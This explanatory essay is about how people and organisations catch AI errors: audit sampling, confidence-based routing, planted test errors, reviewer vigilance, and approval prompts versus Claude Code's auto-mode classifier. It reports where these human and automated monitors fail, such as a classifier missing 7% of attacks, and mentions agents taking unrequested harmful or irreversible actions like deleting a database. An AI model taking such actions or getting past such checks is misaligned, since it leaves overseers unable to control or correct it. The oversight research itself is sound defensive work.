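If half of the missed errors later surface without the user checking for them, even a user who checks almost nothing will very probably learn that something is wrong. Selective feedback is therefore a serious problem mainly where errors stay hidden. How long an error takes to surface also matters, and the table does not include this delay. If the IRS writes to the illustrator a year later, she may have accepted many other wrong answers by then.

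Experience doesn't always correct people, even when the facts are easy to measure. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The trial measured speed and used tools that are now old, but programmers can time their work much more easily than they can count the errors they missed. In Qi and Wang's own model, people who overrate an AI put in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse.

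Users do learn some of a chatbot's weaknesses. When people in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) explained why they trusted or doubted chatbots, they most often mentioned mathematical errors and made-up references. Some also described checking as a habit unrelated to distrust. If they really do check out of habit, growing trust wouldn't stop them from finding errors.

But the weaknesses they named are fairly easy to discover. A student can redo a calculation, and a search won't find a reference that doesn't exist. A false rule about cryptocurrency gives no similar sign of being wrong, so users could become wary of the errors that are easy to notice while still trusting the chatbot on the rest. Claude itself judged success, so the higher success rate of long-standing Claude users may count answers with the same hard-to-notice errors as successes.

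Public incidents can warn people about errors they would never have found themselves. A news story about a chatbot that misled a taxpayer might have led the illustrator to check the IRS website. It would help her less with a question about local parking rules, because she would have to recognize that the same weakness applied there.

### Where errors surface by themselves

People find errors most reliably when the work has to function or when someone else has a reason to examine it. A programmer finds out immediately when code doesn't run. A bookkeeper may catch a wrong total when comparing it with the bank statement, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited in a court filing.

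Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of parts of a program. A defect that the tests miss can therefore increase a developer's trust in the AI. The defect may not cause a failure for months, and by then the developer may not connect it with the AI.

Errors that lead people to do nothing are especially hard to notice, as with the paper that an academic discarded because of a wrong label. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she won't apply, so no official will correct her. A summary of a report can stay wrong indefinitely if nobody else reads the report.

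Institutions can have the same blind spot. Naito discusses patent examination, litigation and peer review, where no mechanical test can establish that a submission is sound, though parts of it, such as references, can be easy to test. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Peer reviewers had let these papers through, and the suspect references were found because someone later looked for them.

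An institution responds to the errors it finds, and the number it finds can stay the same while the number it misses grows. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 5% of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers catch 60% of those errors. They find 30 and miss 20. If submissions double and the overworked reviewers catch only 30%, they still find 30, but they now miss 70.

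## Choosing which answers to check

A busy chatbot user can still choose which answers to check, just as an overworked journal can choose which papers get a careful second reading. In the three-kind model's later query mix, the user asks 1,000 questions, of which 500 are routine, 300 specialised and 200 niche. The chatbot gets 10, 30 and 60 of these wrong, respectively, or 100 in total. The user has time for 100 checks, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time.

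If she picks 100 answers at random, about 10 will be wrong and she will catch 8. If she picks 100 answers to niche questions, about 30 will be wrong and she will catch 24. She catches three times as many errors for the same effort, but she has to know which questions are niche and that the model does worst on them. Other ways of choosing answers require her to know different things.

| Which 100 answers she checks | What she needs to know | Errors caught |
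|---|---|---|
| Random ones | Nothing about the answers | 8 |
| A random sample of each kind, sized to estimate the error rate | The kind of each question, and roughly how often each kind goes wrong | 12 |
| Important ones | How much each error would cost | 8 |
| Ones on unfamiliar subjects | When she is out of her depth | 15 |
| The model's least confident ones | A confidence score for every answer | 19 to 23 |
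| Niche ones | The kind of each question, and which kind is worst | 24 |
| 80 niche ones and 20 random ones | The same | 21 |

Some of these figures rest on the extra assumptions that half of the questions of each kind are important, that the user recognises half of the niche questions as unfamiliar and also flags a tenth of the others, and that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did in a recent study.

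Even the best of these choices leaves 76 errors uncaught. Someone who can check only a tenth of the answers will miss most of the errors unless the errors are far more concentrated than they are here.

### Estimating errors and catching them

An organisation may want to know how many errors it is letting through, as well as to catch some of them. A random audit can estimate this without any prior knowledge. A stratified audit sorts the answers into groups, checks a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size:

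estimated error rate = sum over kinds of q × (errors found ÷ answers checked)

If checks reveal only 80% of errors, the estimate will be a fifth too low, so the auditor has to divide it by 0.8.

A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most precise estimate. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to q × √(e × (1 − e)), which in the example means 28 checks on routine answers, 36 on specialised ones and 36 on niche ones. The routine checks will probably find no errors, but they are still useful because half of all the answers are routine, so a small mistake about their error rate would distort the total. This audit catches 12 errors, half as many as checking only niche answers.

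In practice, sampling each group of answers in proportion to its size may work nearly as well as Neyman's rule. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% correctly. With 200 checks, audits that took the same number of answers from every group gave estimates that were typically off by 4.6 percentage points, because some groups were tiny. Proportional sampling was typically off by 2.5 points, and Neyman's rule by 2.4, using information that a real auditor wouldn't have.

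By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Grouping the answers therefore helped only a little, and allocating the sample poorly across groups was worse than not grouping at all. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also found modest savings when people review a sample of items that an AI has already judged. Sampling two groups at different rates reduced human reviews by up to 12.9%, with the largest reduction when the AI judge was far more reliable on one group than on the other.

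Another way to reduce human checking is to have a second AI model check the answers and use people only to measure its mistakes. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model and an AI judge on the text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six would have needed fewer human checks than a random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as a random audit. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts almost everything has high accuracy but does little to identify the wrong ones.

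### Why some checks should stay random

A user who checks only niche answers won't notice if the model gets worse at routine ones. Suppose a change in tax law raises the error rate on 500 routine answers from 2% to 20%. She would miss all 90 additional errors.

Suppose she first picks 20 answers at random from all 1,000, then uses the other 80 checks on niche answers. In normal times this catches about 21 errors instead of 24. After the change in the law, it gives her an 81% chance of catching at least one routine error. If the rate were still 2%, the chance would be 15%. One routine error therefore doesn't prove that anything has changed, but it is a good reason to check a few more answers. That warning seems worth catching about three fewer errors in normal times.

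Tax authorities face the same choice. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the IRS selects tax returns for audit, models the current system as an algorithm that picks suspicious returns, plus a small random sample used to estimate errors across all taxpayers. Even a 10% random sample could cut the bias in that estimate by a factor of more than 2.5. According to the study, badly allocated random audits also burden taxpayers unnecessarily.

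*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies the same compromise to auditing data labels. Its method directs most audits to the groups that add most to the uncertainty in the final score, but still samples every group in case its assumptions about them are wrong.

A run of random checks that finds no errors is reassuring only if it is long. If the error rate is p and checks reveal every error, the chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

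p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. Drug-safety specialists use the approximation, known as the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower.

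If 100 random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. With only 20 such checks, the limit is about 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who finds no harm should ask how thorough the search was. If checks catch only 80% of errors, the limit is 3/(n × 0.8), where n is the number of checks. Showing that the error rate is probably below 1% then takes 375 clean checks, instead of the 300 needed if checks caught every error.

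The limit also applies only to the kind of answer the user sampled. If the illustrator had checked 50 filing dates and found them all correct, the limit would have been about 6% for filing dates, but it would not have applied to answers about cryptocurrency.

### Stakes and unfamiliar subjects

Many organisations would find it natural to sort work into tiers by how much harm an error could do. An accountancy firm might check every answer that affects a client's tax bill, one in ten of the answers it uses in routine letters, and none of those it uses to plan office social events.

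In the worked example, checking only important answers catches no more errors than checking at random, but it avoids more harm. If an error in an important answer does ten times as much harm as one in an unimportant answer, random checks avoid 8% of the total harm, checks on important answers 15%, checks on niche answers 24%, and checks on answers that are both important and niche 44%. Tiers avoid much more harm when they are based on error rates as well as stakes, as the rule for when a check is worth making implies.

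It also matters whether the tier depends on the question or on the answer. If the illustrator had decided beforehand to look up any answer about whether income is taxable, the chatbot's wrong answer could not have changed her decision to check.

She could also have decided to check any answer about something she had never dealt with before. She wouldn't have needed to know anything about language models to follow this rule, and it would have led her to check the IRS website. The rule works less well when people don't notice how little they know about a subject. In the example, the user flags 180 answers as unfamiliar, and 34 of them are wrong. Checking 100 of the 180 catches about 15 errors. The rule also misses familiar questions whose answers have changed, such as the size of this year's standard deduction.

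### Routing by the model's confidence

Software can rank every answer by the model's confidence and send the lowest-ranked ones to a person. Some systems prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage. Others run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such a ranking works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

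AUROC is different from calibration, which is whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people choose which answers to check.

In the worked example, ranking answers only by kind gives an AUROC of 0.79. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for that of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, checking the 100 least confident answers in the example would catch about 23 errors with an AUROC of 0.73 and 19 with 0.68, compared with 8 from random checks. Confident errors are a harder problem, because a user who checks only low-confidence answers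 will miss them.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, deal with this by adding spot checks. An auditor reviews every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share, γ, of those above it. Whenever the auditor finds an error, the threshold moves by

η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

π is the probability of auditing that answer. It equals 1 when the answer falls below the threshold and γ when it falls above. The organisation chooses α, the share of errors it is willing to leave unaudited, and η, which controls the step size.

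Suppose α is 20%, γ is 5% and η is 0.01. An error below the threshold lowers it by 0.002, so the auditor reviews slightly fewer answers. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.15. This step is much larger because the auditor checks only one in 20 answers above the threshold, so each error found there represents about 20. Without spot checks, the threshold could only fall, however many confident errors the model made.

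Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors left unaudited differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. This holds even if the confidence scores are meaningless, though bad scores lead to more audits. With the settings above, the margin is one percentage point at 12,000 expected errors and 120 percentage points at 100. The guarantee could therefore be useful to a company that processes millions of decisions, but not to a user whose chatbot makes 100 errors.

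The researchers tested their methods on screening AI responses for safety, annotating interviews, and labelling text and images. The methods mostly kept the share of unaudited errors close to the target, with fewer audits than random selection would have needed. The tests were simulations using existing labels, and in the interview test a stronger language model took the place of the human auditor.

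The method also assumes that an auditor always spots an error. If auditors catch 80% of the errors they review, a system that leaves 20% of errors unaudited will miss 36% of all errors. The threshold will also adjust too little, because it moves only when somebody finds an error.

### When AI helps people judge

Shi and colleagues tested how AI assistance affects people's judgements. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers chose these tasks because they were difficult for models. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

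Without help, the groups got 62.5% of items right, and Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

One kind of assistance used Sonnet to suggest three possible answers, each with a short reason. The suggestions appeared in random order, without showing the model's confidence in each, to discourage people from just accepting its top answer. The other kind used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the answers for which its confidence was high, and people could edit those and answer the rest.

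| | Without help | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's suggestions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. With help, people did 7.3 points better on the items Sonnet got right and 11.5 points better on those Gemini got right. But they became much worse at correcting the model's errors, which is the main reason to have a person check. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this decline.

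Offering alternatives didn't help much. On two of the task sets, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Gemini's approach was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

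In one item, raters chose between two nearly identical replies to a question about music and hormones. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters preferred that reply, as the original user had. Both AI assistants treated the film as irrelevant, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply. The item left out the earlier conversation, so the raters couldn't see whether the film had come up before.

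In these comparisons, the researchers used each kind of assistance with only one model. They also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the comparisons are observational and the groups may have differed in skill or care. But a less skilled group would probably have also done worse on the items the model got right. Instead, people did better on those items and worse on the others, as one would expect if they were following the model, so I would be surprised if differences between the groups explained the whole result.

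The researchers also tried using a routing rule to choose between the person's answer and the model's after collecting both. Across 260 set-ups, even with the best-performing rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide to whether they were right (AUROC 0.64) than the models' stated confidence.

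Confident errors were part of the problem. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time and the router kept it, although the human group's answer was right. Other routers accepted more of the human corrections but also replaced more of the model's right answers with wrong human ones.

Routing questions by subject did no better. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written rules about where people tend to beat AI, drawn from an earlier study, and had it decide from the question alone whether a person or the AI should answer. The results were about 1 point worse than using the AI for everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules improved results on detecting lies but worsened them on questions about culture. A list of subjects on which to distrust AI may therefore need retesting whenever the tasks or models change.

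Sending answers to people may still be useful. Routing here meant replacing the model's answer with the judgement of people who mostly weren't specialists. Opening the IRS website is a different kind of check and could correct an error that neither the illustrator nor the chatbot would have recognised.

### The cost of reaching a target

A company choosing between two AI systems usually sees how accurate each one is, but not how much human review it will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reporting both. An organisation sets a target for the reliability of the whole process, including human review, and then finds the cheapest review policy that meets it. It has to choose the policy using one set of cases and confirm on another set that the policy meets the target.

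They tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

Across the 16 systems, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and was almost unrelated to the system's accuracy, so the most accurate system may not need the least human checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which left so few possible thresholds that the procedure sent every case to a person.

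Coarse confidence scores also make the comparison less exact. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better confidence signal, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest available threshold far overshot the target. Comparing systems at several targets would be fairer.

The larger weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Sonnet 5's policy would still have met the target at 68%, but GPT-5.4's needed at least 80.5%. The study by Shi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the assumption, especially if reviewers see the AI's answer first. The test also counted every failure equally, although the framework lets an organisation set a separate limit on severe ones.

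### Auditing the people who check

Choosing the right answers to check achieves little if the person checking them doesn't understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing that understanding directly at companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. Staff at these companies increasingly approve code and experiments they didn't produce.

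An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, study it and question the people responsible at short notice, as in a thesis defence. Without an AI system answering for them, those people would have to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and why they made their main decisions. They wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a language model, which nobody fully understands. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the gaps.

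Auditors would choose some work for its importance or novelty, some because of warning signs such as very little human review, and some at random. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Nine audits give about a 90% chance if a quarter of the work would fail, but 45 are needed if only 5% would. Random audits are therefore a practical way to discover a widespread loss of understanding, but they would often miss an isolated one.

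No company has piloted these audits, but Bodkin and colleagues studied human review of code in open-source projects from 224 organisations. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes fell to 46% of their earlier level, and on changes with signs of AI use they fell to 36%.

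A company that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have seen almost no decline in the first group. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that the code had fewer problems worth mentioning. Regular contributors also submitted a median of 183% more code, so reviewers may have had less time for each line. Asking reviewers to explain what they had approved would help tell these possibilities apart.

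## Keeping reviewers alert

Asking reviewers to explain what they have approved can show that their attention has slipped, but only after the work has gone through. Airports test baggage screeners during their shifts by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray images of bags.

### False threats at the airport

Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener raises the alarm, a message explains that the threat was artificial. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe two other messages, one for when the screener fails to spot the artificial threat in time and one for when the screener raises an alarm on a bag to which the software has added nothing.

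Without the false threats, screeners would get almost no feedback, because real bombs are so rare. The false threats also make targets more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if they catch too few false threats. Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats.

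That figure doesn't show that the system helps people find real weapons, since there was no comparison with screeners working without it. Laboratory experiments give better but mixed evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was breaking up the task with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, but it also caused more false alarms.

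*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested planting targets throughout a task. When people received feedback, they missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit barely extended to kinds of target that the researchers hadn't planted. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over double screening, so an organisation that can afford a second reviewer may gain nothing by planting errors.

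### Planting errors in AI answers

Suppose an accountancy firm has junior staff review AI answers before they go to clients. Its software could occasionally replace a correct answer with a wrong one, wait for the reviewer to approve or reject it, then reveal the swap and present the original answer for review.

The firm would have to choose carefully which errors to plant. If practice at catching one kind of error does little to help reviewers catch others, planting wrong filing dates would mostly teach them to catch wrong filing dates, and the firm would have to plant false rules about cryptocurrency for them to learn to catch those. Planting errors mainly among niche answers, rather than at random, would raise vigilance where the model is weakest instead of everywhere. Too many planted errors would make reviewers reject correct answers, so the firm would also have to count false alarms.

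The planted errors would have to look real, which is difficult even at airports. When 51 screeners rated 600 images containing false threats, they judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much rarer (8%) when the software had put the threat in a bag rather than among loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws may start looking for those instead of for weapons. If planted tax errors were in a noticeably different style, reviewers might likewise look for the style instead of for mistakes. The firm could avoid this by reusing the model's real mistakes that an earlier audit had caught.

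A planted error could also reach clients. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and planting 200 more errors raises the detection rate from 70% to 80%. Reviewers then catch ten more real errors, but they also approve 40 planted ones, which the software has to withdraw. If more than ten of those 40 still reach clients, clients receive more wrong answers than they would have without the programme.

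Software should manage that easily if no answer can leave the system before the reviewer learns of the swap. But a reviewer might copy the text into an email first, or remember the false rule and forget the correction. Planting errors therefore suits organisations that review work before releasing it. It would be reckless in the illustrator's chatbot, because she could read a planted claim that small amounts of crypto income are exempt and close the window before the correction appeared.

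Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might also start working to get a good score. Individual scores would be unreliable, since a reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Such a score may be enough to justify offering a break but not a reprimand.

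### Pauses, explanations and warnings

Other measures, called cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and think as they decide, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, or by making them wait. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that they reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most.

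Later work has tried to interrupt people less often. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, intervened only when a person's trust was very high or low. Graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

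When trust rose above 8, some participants saw a counter-explanation, which gave reasons the AI might be wrong. In those moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than among people who got no such help. When trust fell below 5, others saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and they rejected fewer correct answers. These results cover only the problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

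Always showing explanations worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people who saw a counter-explanation on every problem did worse than those who never saw one. Perhaps they stopped reading the explanations closely because they appeared every time.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays on the science questions. Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before their final choice reduced overreliance. Telling distrustful people for ten seconds that the AI was thinking had little effect. The supporting explanations may also have helped partly because people had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

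The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama, in a comparison with 30 people in each group.

| When trust was | What people did | No intervention | Explanation matched to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Accepted a wrong answer | 56% | 42% |
| Below 5 | Rejected a right answer | 65% | 44% |

These experiments partly replicate the 2021 result, because they also found that a forced pause reduced overreliance. But forcing people to slow down was one of the remedies that failed when they searched for rare targets. A pause can help people use knowledge they already have. For example, a doctor might remember a symptom that doesn't fit. It would have done little to help the illustrator, who knew nothing about how crypto is taxed.

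The interventions also respond to trust rather than to the chance of an error. A user who trusts a chatbot because of its routine answers would have to pause on routine and niche answers alike, which raises her scrutiny of both for as long as she trusts it. A pause only on niche questions would better target likely errors, however much she trusted the chatbot.

Software would also need an estimate of how much someone trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the record of each session, including how often the AI had been right, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. Ordinary chatbots have even less information to use, because they usually have no record of whether their answers were right.

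A model that expresses uncertainty can direct people's attention to likely errors if it is less confident when it is wrong. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) reviews several experiments on this and related measures. In one, expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance, and in another, highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. In a third, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but measures of this kind often took extra time and didn't reliably improve people's decisions about when to rely on the model.

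A permanent disclaimer worked in that third experiment, but it encourages the same caution about every answer. Links to sources are better targeted because a person who follows one can discover that a particular answer is wrong. In another experiment, sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong ones. None of these cues helps much if the model is confidently wrong and the user doesn't open the source.

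### Lower trust, same behaviour

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool, also called PaperTrail, that should make it easier to see which parts of a language model's answer about scientific papers need checking. It breaks the answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and shows relevant claims that the answer left out. It can still miss some unsupported statements and omissions. In tests on two existing datasets, its method for extracting claims recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other.

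Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with source citations for another. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that a language model had written about research on Mars missions. They could ask the model questions and open the papers.

Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. But they kept about as much of the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance as

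1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

after leaving out common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 such words and someone replaces 50, the score is 0.75. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This measure counts edits, not checks. Someone who verified every sentence and found no mistakes would score 1, the same as someone who read nothing. One participant made no edits but questioned the model to verify its answers. The study also didn't count how many errors remained in the final texts, so PaperTrail could have helped people correct a few important words without changing the score much. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

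Still, many participants described the gap between what they thought and what they did. More than half mentioned the time limit, and the system was slow. One said that a lack of time had made them rely on the AI more and check it less. Another didn't believe everything the AI said but thought it was close enough for the task. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface, and some complained that it was cluttered.

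The rule for when a check is worth making helps explain how people can trust AI answers less without checking them more. Suppose an error would cost a researcher $100 and a check would catch it 80% of the time. If a tool raises her estimate of the share of claims that are wrong from 5% to 10%, the value of checking a claim rises from $4 to $8. If a check takes $10 worth of her time, she will still skip it, although a survey of her trust would suggest that the tool had worked. For her to start checking, the tool would have to make checks quicker, or her employer would have to give her more time.

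Behaviour can also change without a change in attitude. A ten-second pause makes everyone wait, including those who are sure the AI is right. But people can wait, just as they can click "approve", without checking the answer, so researchers still have to measure whether they catch more errors.

### Should people approve every action?

The strictest way to change behaviour is to stop an AI agent from taking any action until a person approves it. The argument for this is that some actions are hard to undo. A supervisor who has to approve the deletion of a customer database can refuse it, but noticing the deletion a minute later is too late. Approval also leaves a record of who allowed each action.

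In the 2026 study that found experienced users approve less often and interrupt more often, Anthropic argued against requiring approval of every action an agent takes. It said such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so the rate alone isn't alarming. But many users also avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether.

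An experiment with planted commands gives stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

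Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it flags as risky. It blocked 89% of the commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it stopped. Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

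Anthropic was explaining a change to its own product, and the test may make people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocked safe ones. Still, if ordinary programmers caught three times the testers' 13.6%, they would approve most dangerous commands.

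Data from real sessions suggest the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less conclusive because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

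This evidence doesn't show that being able to intervene is enough. A person can stop an agent only if she notices a problem in time, and in Anthropic's earlier study only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user wanted to do the next step herself. Auto mode mostly replaces human attention with a second automated check, which can also miss problems. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of artificial attacks in tests.

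People may consider each approval request more carefully if they get fewer of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and the company introduced these plans so people could review the whole job at once. Some users will reject a plan because they changed their minds and not because they found an error, but the rejections at least suggest that people read the plans. But reviewing a plan can't catch an action that departs from it, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan.

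Mitchell and colleagues propose asking for explicit verification only before consequential steps. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, Claude classified about 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. If software could recognise these reliably, a person supervising 1,000 actions would get about eight requests instead of 1,000. Anthropic's own advice is similar, since it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

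Reviewers who must approve every action spread their attention evenly over safe and risky steps, and they soon pay less attention to all of them. If they are asked only about irreversible steps, they focus on where mistakes do the most harm, which may not be where mistakes are most common. For example, an agent that reads an outdated tax rule and puts the wrong figure in a draft has done nothing irreversible, so nobody would be asked to check it.

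### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to defer to the system.

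Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For other high-risk systems, oversight must suit the system's risks, context and autonomy. This allows checks that focus on likely errors, but the article sets no minimum detection rate. A provider could train overseers to recognise automation bias without showing that they catch more of the system's mistakes.

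In July 2026, the European Union postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
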